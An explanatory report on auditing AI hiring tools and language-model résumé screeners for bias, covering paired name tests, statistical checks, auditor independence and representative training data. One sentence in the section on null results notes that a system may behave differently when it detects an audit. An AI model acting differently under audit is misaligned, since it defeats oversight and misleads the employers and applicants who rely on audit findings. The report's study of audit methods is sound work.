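Companies limit access to protect trade secrets, privacy and security. Cen and Alur therefore recommend that any access beyond the black-box minimum depend on the claim the auditor has to prove.

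### The paired test, step by step

The employers in the economists' original experiments could judge each fictitious application only once. A language model can judge the same application under any number of names, as often as the auditor likes. A test of a model that reads résumés has six steps:

1. Collect applications that contain no names, pronouns or other signs of group membership, and choose the jobs.
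2. Choose the signal, such as names, and use many examples of it so that the result does not depend on one name.
3. Create the versions of each application and check that nothing else differs.
4. Submit each version separately, with the instruction and settings the employer uses.
5. Submit some applications again without any change, to see how much the answers vary by chance.
6. Compare the versions of each application with one another.

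For yes-or-no answers, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test in the last step. If b is the number of pairs in which only the White name got a "yes", and c the number in which only the Black name did, the test statistic is:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

With GPT-3.5-turbo, b was 953 and c was 443, so χ² is 509²/1,396, or about 186, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test assumes the pairs are independent, but four pairs came from each job posting. The researchers therefore also treated each posting as a single unit, which did not change their conclusions.

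The fifth step is easy to get wrong. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) gave models identical profiles under names from six groups. One model returned a different score on about two-thirds of repeated identical requests. In an early draft, the researchers found that the gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two identical runs, and took this for a substantial disparity. But chance alone produces a ratio of about 2.25, because two random draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.128 standard deviations on average, while the highest and lowest of six differ by 2.534. The correct comparison is with the gap between the highest and lowest of six identical runs.

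### Conflicting results from language models

*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) used 2,484 anonymised résumés from 24 occupational categories, with twelve versions of each, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. For example, a man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic". Five models, including GPT-4o-mini and a DeepSeek model, estimated a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the male versions received higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o-mini as a recruiter, the gap was $899 a year. Differences by race were less consistent.

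Because several things changed at once, the gap might have come from the descriptive words. To check, the researchers took 300 of the résumés and also paired male names, titles and pronouns with the female-coded words, and female ones with the male-coded words. They did this with four models in both roles. The words affected the estimates in all eight combinations of model and role, but the names, titles and pronouns did so in only four, where they accounted for between a third and three-fifths of the gap. The rest of the gap is weaker evidence of bias, since an employer might have a reason to pay a "technical lead" more than a "people manager".

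Gao and colleagues changed only the names and found a different pattern when models decided whom to call for a phone screen. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, but ten of the twelve other models tested for sex bias favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points (2.12 for DeepSeek-V3.1). A model could recommend women more often and still suggest lower pay for them, so the two studies do not necessarily contradict each other. An employer that uses a model for both screening and pay would need to test it on each task.

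*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Its hiring test used 12 invented profiles, each paired with 40 names. Black names scored 0.047 points higher than White names on a five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple testing. In the hiring tests by Morla and colleagues, White men's names scored lowest in every significant result. The groups' averages differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100, and the researchers could not explain the result.

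Earlier studies disagree just as much. According to Keita and colleagues, An and others (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it scored women higher but Black men lower. Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates once they added realistic details about the employer and job.

Most of these effects would not breach the four-fifths rule. If GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 50% of White applicants, a gap of 2.12 points would give Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.96, but 212 fewer of every 10,000 Black applicants would get an interview. The evidence does not show that language models in general favour any one group, so an employer has to test the model it uses.

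### What a null result shows

A test that finds no significant difference rules out only effects it was sensitive enough to detect. In Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, the gap in shortlisting rates was −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 0.2. A gap as large as the one in GPT-3.5-turbo is therefore very unlikely for these models and names, but a gap of a few tenths of a point is still possible.

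An auditor can check a test's sensitivity by adding a known disparity to the data. When Vohra and Ravikiran added a disparity of 0.50 to the medical triage rankings, the test estimated it at 0.48. It estimated an added disparity of 0.10 at 0.08, but the confidence interval included zero, so that result was also consistent with no disparity.

An auditor can also decide beforehand how large an effect would matter, then check whether the data can exclude an effect of that size. An earlier study of models ranking applicants for charitable aid had reported a penalty of 0.067 places. With extra data, Vohra and Ravikiran could exclude a penalty above 0.052 places in hiring. In lending and triage, they could not detect penalties below 0.132 and 0.232 places respectively, so a penalty of 0.067 places might exist there.

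Some designs cannot reveal a preference. The models declared a tie every time they ranked four copies of one application under different names, or copies that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Being listed first raised a candidate by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least comparable to any demographic effect in the rankings. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* attributes this to asking for ratings or rankings, but the original experiment found no significant reversal between those formats. Auditors who use ranked lists should vary the order so that each group appears equally often in each position.

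A system may behave differently when it can detect an audit, so good test results do not guarantee the same behaviour in ordinary use.

### What a name signals

Names can suggest social status, birthplace and age as well as race and sex. Morla and colleagues asked ten volunteers to rate the 30 names in their test. They identified the intended race every time, but they also judged the Black names to be lower in social status in 56% of ratings, and never judged the White names that way. In 95% of ratings of the Hispanic names, they assumed the person was born abroad. First names also suggest age because they go in and out of fashion. An American called Brad is probably older than one called Isabella, and both names were in the test.

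If a model gives lower scores to applicants with Black names, it might be responding to race, to perceived class or to both. The applicants are disadvantaged either way, but the auditor should describe the result as an effect of the names. To isolate race, the auditor would need Black and White names that people associate with the same class and age.

Other signals have their own problems. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that different signals of the same group produced different average results. Models may also miss a signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group in full profiles. The models recognised the Black, Asian, Arab and Hispanic versions almost every time. They recognised the White versions only 8% of the time and mostly answered that they could not tell.

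An audit's findings also depend on what the auditor asks the model to do. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) distinguishes a model's associations from its decisions. If a model links a surname with an elite university, the auditor still has to test whether it would treat an applicant with that surname differently.

### Why results expire

A result applies to the version of the model that the auditor tested. Gao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names by 0.61 points and GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap. Of two Llama models that Meta released four months apart in 2024, the smaller favoured Black names by 3.01 points and the larger showed no significant gap. A vendor that replaces the model inside its screener therefore needs a new test, even if the product looks the same to employers.

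Changing the prompt can also change the result. Keita and colleagues found that asking models to act as a senior expert increased the salary gap in some and reduced it in others. Vohra and Ravikiran detected no effect from two rewordings of their hiring instructions, but an auditor cannot know in advance whether a rewording will affect the result. Karvonen and Marks found that simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details.

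Gao and colleagues used only entry-level postings, so their results may not hold for senior jobs. An audit report should therefore record the model version, prompt, settings and jobs tested, and the employer should repeat the test when any of these changes.

### The limits of invented applicants

New York City lets auditors use test data in some circumstances, but the results depend on how they construct the data. Suppose a screener passes 50% of applicants without gaps in employment and 10% of those with gaps. Among the real applicants, 40% of women and 10% of men have gaps. The screener then passes 34% of women and 46% of men, an impact ratio of 0.74. If the auditor instead invents applicants and gives gaps to equal shares of men and women, the ratio will be 1.00, because the test data leave out the difference in gaps that lowers women's pass rate.

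Invented profiles may also leave out information that real recruiters need. Morla and colleagues asked one practitioner in each field to review their profiles, and the reviewers agreed with 83% of the labels for how strong each case was. The hiring reviewer could not judge three profiles because they did not state the seniority of the job. The researchers therefore say they have not established that a disparity in their test would appear in real cases.

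A deliberate search for bias cannot show how common it is either. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model invent everyday decisions and make them in the role of people from different groups. They examined 804 combinations of an activity and a trait such as race, and collected 506 cases with a significant disparity. If a scenario showed no significant disparity, they could replace it up to three times. With four attempts at the 5% level, chance alone could produce a "significant" case for up to 19% of combinations (1 − 0.95⁴). The search found far more than that, but the researchers warn that their collection is not an estimate of how often bias occurs.

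### Who pays the auditor and sets the scope

An employer or vendor that hires an auditor usually pays the fee and can negotiate which tools and records the audit covers. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to accept a narrow scope. New York City's law defines who counts as independent, but rules of this kind do not specify how to conduct an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that the field has no agreed procedures, so auditors have to devise their own. Confidentiality agreements often keep the methods and results from the public.

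Poor audits can do harm by giving people false assurance. Using an audit to lend credibility to an inadequate system is called "audit washing", and even a detailed professional standard can make it easier.

### Compliance without assurance: the DNA software audits

*Compliant But Unsatisfactory* examines ASB 018, a 2020 standard for software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. The software compares DNA from a crime scene with a sample from a suspect and produces a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect contributed to the DNA than if an unknown person did. A laboratory has to test the software before using it in criminal cases, and courts may treat compliance with the standard as a reason to admit the results as evidence.

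The researchers studied five audit reports, more than 280 pages in all, on a DNA analysis program called STRmix. Under a permissive reading, all five complied with the standard. But a main purpose of the standard is to establish which kinds of DNA sample the software can analyze reliably, and none of the reports set such limits based on the errors the auditors found.

The tests also left out an important source of error. An analyst has to tell the software how many people contributed to a sample. In a New York laboratory's audit, analysts underestimated the number in 25 of 40 samples from five people. Two other laboratories gave the software the correct number during testing, so their results did not show how it would perform when an analyst got the number wrong. Maryland's report gave false negative rates of up to 16% and stated that the software had performed "as expected", without having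 defined an acceptable rate. Two reports carried the developer's copyright, which suggests that the developer may have done some or all of the testing.

The standard's wording allowed all this. Laboratories must "address" accuracy and "consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors, but they do not have to measure that effect, set a pass mark or restrict the software's use. Three of the five reports were written before the standard existed, which suggests that laboratories could comply without changing what they did.

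The study has limits. About 100 such reports probably exist, and the five public ones all concern one program. The researchers chose the most lenient reading of each requirement, and an official assessor might be stricter. Two of the researchers often testify as expert witnesses in cases involving this kind of evidence. Even so, the study shows how an audit can satisfy every written requirement and still leave open the question that matters to a court. The same could happen with a résumé screener if a rule required auditors to "consider" race and sex but did not specify a test or a consequence for failing it.

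### The case for paid private auditors

A contract can give a paid auditor access that journalists and academics rarely get. Lam and colleagues, whose company BABL AI sells audits under New York City's law, argue that safeguards can make paid audits trustworthy, as in financial auditing. These could include banning auditors from selling other services to the same client, making them legally liable for false assurance, or having the government choose the auditor.

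One proposal is a "criterion audit", in which an accredited auditor decides whether a system meets a public list of requirements. Each requirement must be specific enough for the auditor to give a clear answer, and the auditor must publish at least some of the results. Such an audit would address the vagueness of the DNA standard and let outsiders see what a pass means.

Their proposal is weaker on who does the testing. The auditor could test the system directly, but Lam and colleagues prefer that the company test it and the auditor check the company's evidence. They argue that this keeps auditors from judging their own work and is more efficient for large companies. But the auditor may then never see a problem the company did not look for. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct testing may better protect against rubber-stamping.

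The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to pay for an independent audit of this type every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The auditors followed ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. They inspected documents, interviewed managers and checked that controls worked at a particular moment. These methods suit accounting systems that change little, but a recommendation system responds to its users and can behave differently from how its documents describe it. The auditors also used inconsistent methods to assess the same legal duties.

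Solarova and colleagues cite research showing why company documents and explanations are not enough for an audit. TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues recommend that auditors simulate users and observe how the platform responds. They also warn of "audit capture", in which an auditor becomes financially dependent on the platform, and mention rotating audit firms and publicly funded auditors as alternatives.

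Safeguards on payment would therefore not be enough for an audit of a résumé screener. A regulator or standards body would also need to specify which jobs to test, how large a disparity is acceptable and what happens if the screener exceeds it. The paid auditor would then run its own paired tests and calculate selection rates from the employer's original records rather than rely on the vendor's summary.

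## What does it mean for training data to be representative, and how is it checked?

Training data is representative if it reflects the target population, the people on whom the system will be used. But it can reflect them in several ways, and *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning* (Chasalow and Levy, 2021) traces disagreements over the word back to the late 19th century. The EU requires the data used to develop some AI systems to be "sufficiently representative", so the meaning can matter legally.

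A vendor that calls the data behind its résumé screener representative could mean that:

- each group has the same share of the records as of the target population
- every group has enough records for training and testing
- the records cover the conditions of use, such as every type of job and region
- the records are typical of their groups

### How the meanings conflict

Suppose 60% of the target population belongs to group A, 25% to group B and 15% to group C, and the developer can collect 1,200 records. A proportional dataset has 720, 300 and 180 records from the three groups. If the developer instead collects 400 from each group so that group C has enough records, group C makes up a third of the data.

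Weighting can partly resolve this conflict. If each record from group A counts as 1.8 people, each from B as 0.75 and each from C as 0.45, the totals return to 720, 300 and 180, but the developer still has 400 real people from group C. Chasalow and Levy credit the statistician Jerzy Neyman with the underlying idea, published in 1934, that a disproportionate sample can result from a representative method. For the weights to be right, researchers must know each person's chance of selection. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used such a design when they included all of the most prominent sites, only 0.001% of the total, and weighted the results to match the whole collection. An employer's old personnel files rarely come from a designed sample, so nobody knows the right weights for the people missing from them.

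Coverage can also conflict with proportionality. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022), in *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, trained models to predict income from census data, using samples of about 31,000 Californians. One type of sample matched the state's mix of age, sex and race. Another covered the range of people more evenly by favouring those with unusual combinations of characteristics.

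| | Proportional sample | Coverage sample |
|---|---|---|
| Average squared error in California | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gap in predictions between White and Native American people (0 means none) | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The proportional sample was better on average for Californians, while the coverage sample produced more similar predictions for the two groups. When applied to the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, models trained on the coverage sample gave better predictions in 41 of the 50 places. An employer that plans to use a screener in new regions might therefore prefer a coverage sample, even if the screener is somewhat less accurate where the employer collected the data.

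Typical records are useful for building tests for bias. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard mention researchers who built such a test from the ten most common first names for each race and sex. But a résumé screener trained only on typical examples would learn little about people with unusual careers.

Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard also reviewed 140 papers that introduced new datasets at two AI conferences in 2021. Coverage was the most common of the meanings listed above, appearing in 93 papers, while 25 referred to proportionality. Twelve papers claimed without justification that their data was representative.

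No dataset can match a population in every respect, because nobody can check every trait and every combination of traits. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (2020) therefore treats representativeness as dimension-specific. A vendor should state which population its data represents, in which sense and on which traits.

### How to check a dataset

The developer first defines the target population. For the résumé screener, this might be everyone who will apply for an employer's warehouse jobs next year. The developer then needs reference figures for that population. Last year's applicants are one source, but they exclude people who never saw the employer's advertisements. Census figures for local warehouse workers include those people, but also many who would never apply.

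Next, the developer compares each group's share of the data with its share of the target population. Suppose the screener has 2,000 training records:

| Group | Target share | Share of data | Records | Records at target share | Data share / target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 75% | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1.25 |
| B | 25% | 17% | 340 | 500 | 0.68 |
| C | 15% | 8% | 160 | 300 | 0.53 |

Group C has about half the records it would have in a proportional dataset. Chance is not a plausible explanation, since 95% of random samples of this size would contain between about 269 and 331 people from group C. The developer should find out why the others are missing.

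The developer could make the shares match by discarding 860 records from group A and 73 from group B. But the program would still have only 160 records from group C, and it would have fewer from groups A and B. To match the shares without discarding anything, the developer would need 285 more records from group B and 215 more from group C.

The comparison should include combinations of traits. Suppose a different dataset of 2,000 records is half women and 15% group C, exactly like its target population. It could still contain 270 men and only 30 women from group C. If half of group C in the target population are women, there should be 150. However, combining traits can leave few people in each group. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard combined two sexes, nine racial categories and three age bands to get 54 groups, which would average only 37 people each in a dataset of 2,000.

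The developer also compares labels and missing values across groups, because a record may count towards a group's share and still be unusable. If 40 of the 160 people in group C have no performance review, a program that learns from reviews has only 120 examples from that group. If 20% of those reviews are good, only 24 of them are examples of success. If the share of good reviews differs between groups, the developer needs to know who wrote the reviews and by what standard.

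### Why the number of people matters

As with impact ratios, the precision of a group's error rate depends on the number of people, not their share of the data. Suppose the developer tests the screener on 2,000 new records with the same mix of groups, and it misjudges 10% of the people in each. The 95% margin of error for a group of n people is:

1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / n)

The margin of error is 1.5 percentage points for the 1,500 people in group A, 3.2 for the 340 in group B and 4.6 for the 160 in group C. Group C's true error rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%.

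Many developers have only one dataset, so they set aside part of it for testing. If they set aside a fifth, the test includes only 32 people from group C. A 10% error rate then amounts to errors on about three people, and the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points.

To measure group C's error rate as precisely as group A's, the developer needs 1,500 people from group C. A proportional dataset would need 10,000 records to include that many. The formula also assumes that the people tested are a random sample of their group. If all 1,500 came from one office, the result might not apply elsewhere.

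### Documenting the source

Finally, the developer records where the data came from and what the check found. *Datasheets for Datasets*, a 2018 paper by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, proposed that creators publish a standard document with each dataset. In it, they should explain why they made the dataset, how they collected it and whether it is a sample of a larger set. If it is, they should also state whether the sample is representative and how they verified this.

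Many popular datasets come with little information about how their data was collected and prepared. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked the documentation of 100 datasets from four public repositories against a list based largely on datasheets. Very few datasets had more than half of the listed items. The download pages described the records for 92% of the datasets, but explained the sampling, cleaning or labelling for only 39% and gave the collection period for 19%. Practice may have changed since the study first appeared in 2023, and some of the missing details may be in papers elsewhere.

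More recent figures also show large gaps in documentation. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.92 million models on the sharing site Hugging Face declared their training datasets in the site's data fields. This count includes many obscure models, since more than nine in ten had no "likes". Of 3,338 datasets the study traced, 34.7% had no README, the file that describes a project.

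Documentation requirements seem to help. NeurIPS, one of the two conferences in Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard's review, required documentation for new datasets, and all 108 NeurIPS papers in the review described how the researchers had obtained their data. In the study by Rondina and colleagues, every dataset on one repository had information about missing values, while none did on another. The researchers attribute such differences partly to the fields each repository provides. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026) refers to a proposed standard from September 2025 that includes a template for documenting datasets.

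### Where the check fails

Sometimes no reference figures exist. An employer may not know what share of its future applicants will have a disability or speak a minority dialect. As *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains, nobody can demonstrate that a sample represents a population whose distribution is unknown. Matching the sample to the population on race and sex does not show that it matches on these other traits. Chasalow and Levy quote the statistician Margaret Hogg, who argued that only a random sample justifies inferring a match on untested traits from a match on tested ones.

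The group labels may also be wrong or disputed. In the study of North Carolina voters by Xin and colleagues, labels inferred from names and addresses would have put the Black share of voters at about 20.5%, compared with 23.4% by the voters' own reports. A developer who relied on such labels could find a shortage that did not exist or miss a real one. Das, Guha and Semaan (2025), in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, point out that technical resources rarely explain how their creators defined race or gender. A Bengali name, for example, may suggest that a person was born into a Hindu or Muslim community, but the person may not identify with that religion.

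Even accurate records of past applicants may not represent future ones. The mix of applicants can change when an employer opens an office in another city or advertises at different universities. Data on employees' performance is narrower because it includes only people the employer hired. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard consider it practically impossible to anticipate every such change. They recommend monitoring systems in use and, where the risks are high, first running them in "shadow mode", in which the system makes predictions but nobody acts on them.

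### Text collected from the web

Representativeness is hardest to check for large language models, because they learn mainly from text collected from the web, which has no defined target population. The developer could compare the text with the people who will use the model, the people who write online or the people the text describes. These populations differ, and much of the text does not identify its author's race or sex.

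A major source of training data is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's collection of more than 300 billion web pages. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), Common Crawl leaves out pages that require a login, and therefore much of social media. Developers usually filter it further to remove duplicates, hate speech and adult content, which can change whose writing remains. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 24% of Common Crawl pages with enough text to analyse contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

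Researchers can still measure particular features of the text. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British spellings or words and counted how often each form appeared. The American forms were more common in all six collections of text used for initial training. In one version of Common Crawl, their share averaged 75% for spelling and 67% for vocabulary. They were also more common in all 21 datasets used for later training. The researchers conclude that American English is overrepresented, but their statistical test compares it with an even split, which is not the actual share of any population. Testing for overrepresentation would first require deciding whether the right reference is all English speakers, all English writing or the model's expected users.

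A dataset's language does not show which people it represents, since a Spanish-language dataset might contain text only from Spain. *AtlasNLP* (Nwatu, Amare and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract information on 13,462 datasets from research papers, and people checked samples of the results. Explicit evidence linked the content to a country for 18.2% of the datasets, and 39 of 197 countries had no such dataset. *AtlasNLP* interprets these as gaps in documentation, since data from those countries may exist without a label or outside the papers searched.

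The companies that build the largest models disclose little about their data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose their main data sources and the mix of languages. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the topics companies were least open about. The fall is hard to interpret because the researchers changed most of the indicators and made some stricter.

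EU law now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only four such summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. By early December, *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. The lab gave the OpenAI and Anthropic summaries it had assessed a C or C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most providers named common datasets such as Common Crawl without giving the version, and that no provider listed the websites it had crawled itself. Outsiders therefore cannot reconstruct the data to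 check it.

A high grade would not show that the data is representative either, because the lab grades the quality of the document. But some summaries contain information a bias auditor could use. The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, uses an optional comments field to describe the regional and linguistic characteristics of the training data, including Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian.

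## Does representative training data make a system fair?

Representative training data can make a system more accurate for groups it would otherwise serve badly. Representativeness does not help when the data is misleading, for example because it records prejudiced decisions or measures the wrong thing.

### The face analysis audits

The best-known evidence that the makeup of the data matters comes from face analysis. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. The photographs showed 1,270 members of African and European parliaments, a group with a more even mix of sexes and skin tones than existing test sets. The three products classified 88% to 94% of the faces correctly, but darker-skinned women, who made up 21% of the people, accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

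In August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, researchers repeated the test and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of each group that the software misclassified.

| | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
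| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

The first three companies' overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. IBM had reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women in its own version of the test, but it counted only answers that the software gave a confidence score of at least 99%.

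Poor photographs do not fully explain the original gap. Among South African members, whose photographs were consistently good, Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and no one in any other group. A shortage of training data is a more likely cause. *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021) reports that companies responded to the audit by collecting more data on the groups with high error rates. But the companies had not disclosed their original training data and may also have changed their algorithms, so the audits cannot show how much of the improvement came from the new data.

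Better results on one task may not carry over to another. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including many that judge whether two photographs show the same person. These wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. The figures in the table describe software from 2017 and 2018, not current products. IBM left the face recognition market in 2020.

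### How error falls as a group's records increase

Rolf and colleagues express a model's error for group g as:

error ≈ σ² × n_g^(−p) + τ² × n^(−q) + δ

n_g is the number of training records from the group, and n is the total from all groups. The first term is error that only more records from the group can reduce, the second is error that more records from any group can reduce, and δ is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. Researchers estimate the other values by training models on samples with different sizes and mixes of groups.

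Rolf and colleagues did this for five datasets. One task was to distinguish malignant from benign skin lesions. They measured error as the chance that the model ranks a benign lesion as more suspicious than a malignant one. For patients aged 55 and over, only the first term mattered, and p was about 0.20. Doubling the number of these patients would cut the error by 13%, and halving the error would take 32 times as many. In a task that predicted income, p for women was 0.018, so ten times as many women would reduce the first term by just 4%. The researchers caution that a range of values could fit the same results.

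The first few records from a group usually help most. With the total number of skin images fixed, overall error rose sharply when less than 20% of the images came from older patients, but it changed little when their share was in the middle of the range.

A proportional dataset may therefore not maximize even average accuracy. If the groups are equally hard to learn, the formula implies that each group's ideal share of the data is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). For the earlier population of 60% group A, 25% group B and 15% group C, with p at 0.5, the ideal dataset would be about 51% A, 29% B and 20% C.

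### When a group's share hardly matters

*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) varied a group's share of the data in the last stage of training from 0% to 100%, while keeping the dataset the same size. A model used to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not this stage included any of their X-rays. But a model for skin images was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when this stage included none from that source.

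Their explanation is that a model converts each image into a list of numbers before classifying it. If men and women with the same diagnosis get similar numbers, what the model learns from men also applies to women, but if their numbers differ, the model needs examples of both. Alloula and colleagues measured how far apart the groups' numbers were and found that this predicted how much a group's share of the training data mattered. With two large radiology models, balancing the data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points.

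A developer could measure this separation before paying for more data. But the researchers tested only yes-or-no tasks and broad groups, such as white and non-white patients. They also warn that people could misuse the finding to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

Many developers start from a model that someone else has trained, and that model can bring its own bias. Das and colleagues trained two such base models on each of 19 Bengali datasets, producing 38 models that rate how positive a text is. Of these, 61% gave significantly higher ratings to texts that signalled a male identity, and 24% to texts that signalled a female one. No dataset produced models free of bias, but a base model built for Bengali generally led to less bias than a multilingual one. A vendor that builds its résumé screener on a general-purpose language model therefore cannot tell from its own records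 alone whether the screener is biased.

### The health-cost algorithm

The best-known case of a misleading label involves a type of algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for programmes that give extra care to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The algorithm did not use race. Its label was each patient's total medical cost in the following year, which it predicted accurately for both Black and White patients.

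By that standard, the algorithm worked well. At the median score, for example, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were much sicker than White patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

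Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as transport and work commitments, and to Black patients' experiences with doctors and the health system. An algorithm that predicts cost accurately will therefore underestimate Black patients' needs, and more records of the same kind would only make it better at predicting cost.

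To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the enrolment score with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors also reviewed patients with lower scores, but this did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Enrolling patients at random at each score would have given 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

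The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. New York regulators told UnitedHealth either to show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They reasoned that historic spending favours white patients because they have had better access to care, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*.

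### Labels that record past prejudice

In hiring, the label is often a past decision. Suppose an employer trains its résumé screener on 1,000 past applications, half from men and half from women, exactly like its future applicants. Half the men and half the women are suitable. Employment gaps are unrelated to suitability, but 40% of the women and 10% of the men have them.

The employer's recruiters disliked gaps. They sent interview invitations to 80% of suitable applicants without a gap, 20% of suitable applicants with one, and no unsuitable applicants. The program's inputs are each applicant's qualifications, which show who is suitable, and any gap, but not the applicant's sex. It learns to predict invitations and gives the three groups scores of 0.8, 0.2 and 0, respectively. The employer sets the cut-off at 0.5.

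| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 |
| Suitable, without a gap | 225 | 150 |
| Suitable, with a gap | 25 | 100 |
| Invited by the recruiters | 185 (37%) | 140 (28%) |
| Passed by the screener | 225 (45%) | 150 (30%) |

The data matches the target population perfectly and the program has learned from it without error, yet the impact ratio for women falls from 0.76 under the recruiters to 0.67 under the screener. This happens because the recruiters invited 20% of suitable applicants with gaps, whereas the screener's cut-off rejects them all. The screener passes 90% of suitable men and 60% of suitable women. An auditor who treated the past invitations as correct would see a much smaller difference, since the screener passes 97% of the men the recruiters invited and 86% of the women. Ten times as many records would not help, because they would show the same 20% invitation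 rate.

Labels can also be wrong when the people assigning them aren't prejudiced. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide to AI for clinicians, notes that dermatologists who label training images are less accurate on darker skin. In that case, a developer who collected more images of dark skin would also collect more wrong labels.

### Features that predict less well for one group

A feature that helps predict an outcome for one group can be nearly useless for another. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 Americans to see whether a family history of colorectal cancer predicted who would develop the disease within ten years. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of those who did not. For Black participants the figure was 0.98, so the odds were almost the same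 whether or not they reported a family history.

Black participants made up 69% of the data. The likely problem was the quality of their family histories. They were less likely than White participants to report a relative with the cancer and more likely to say they did not know, although they had higher rates of it themselves.

Zink and colleagues found that a model that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. When they added race and let the effect of family history vary by race, Black participants went from 66% to 74% of the higher-risk half, with no loss of accuracy. An employer that used this method would score applicants differently because of their race, which could be disparate treatment.

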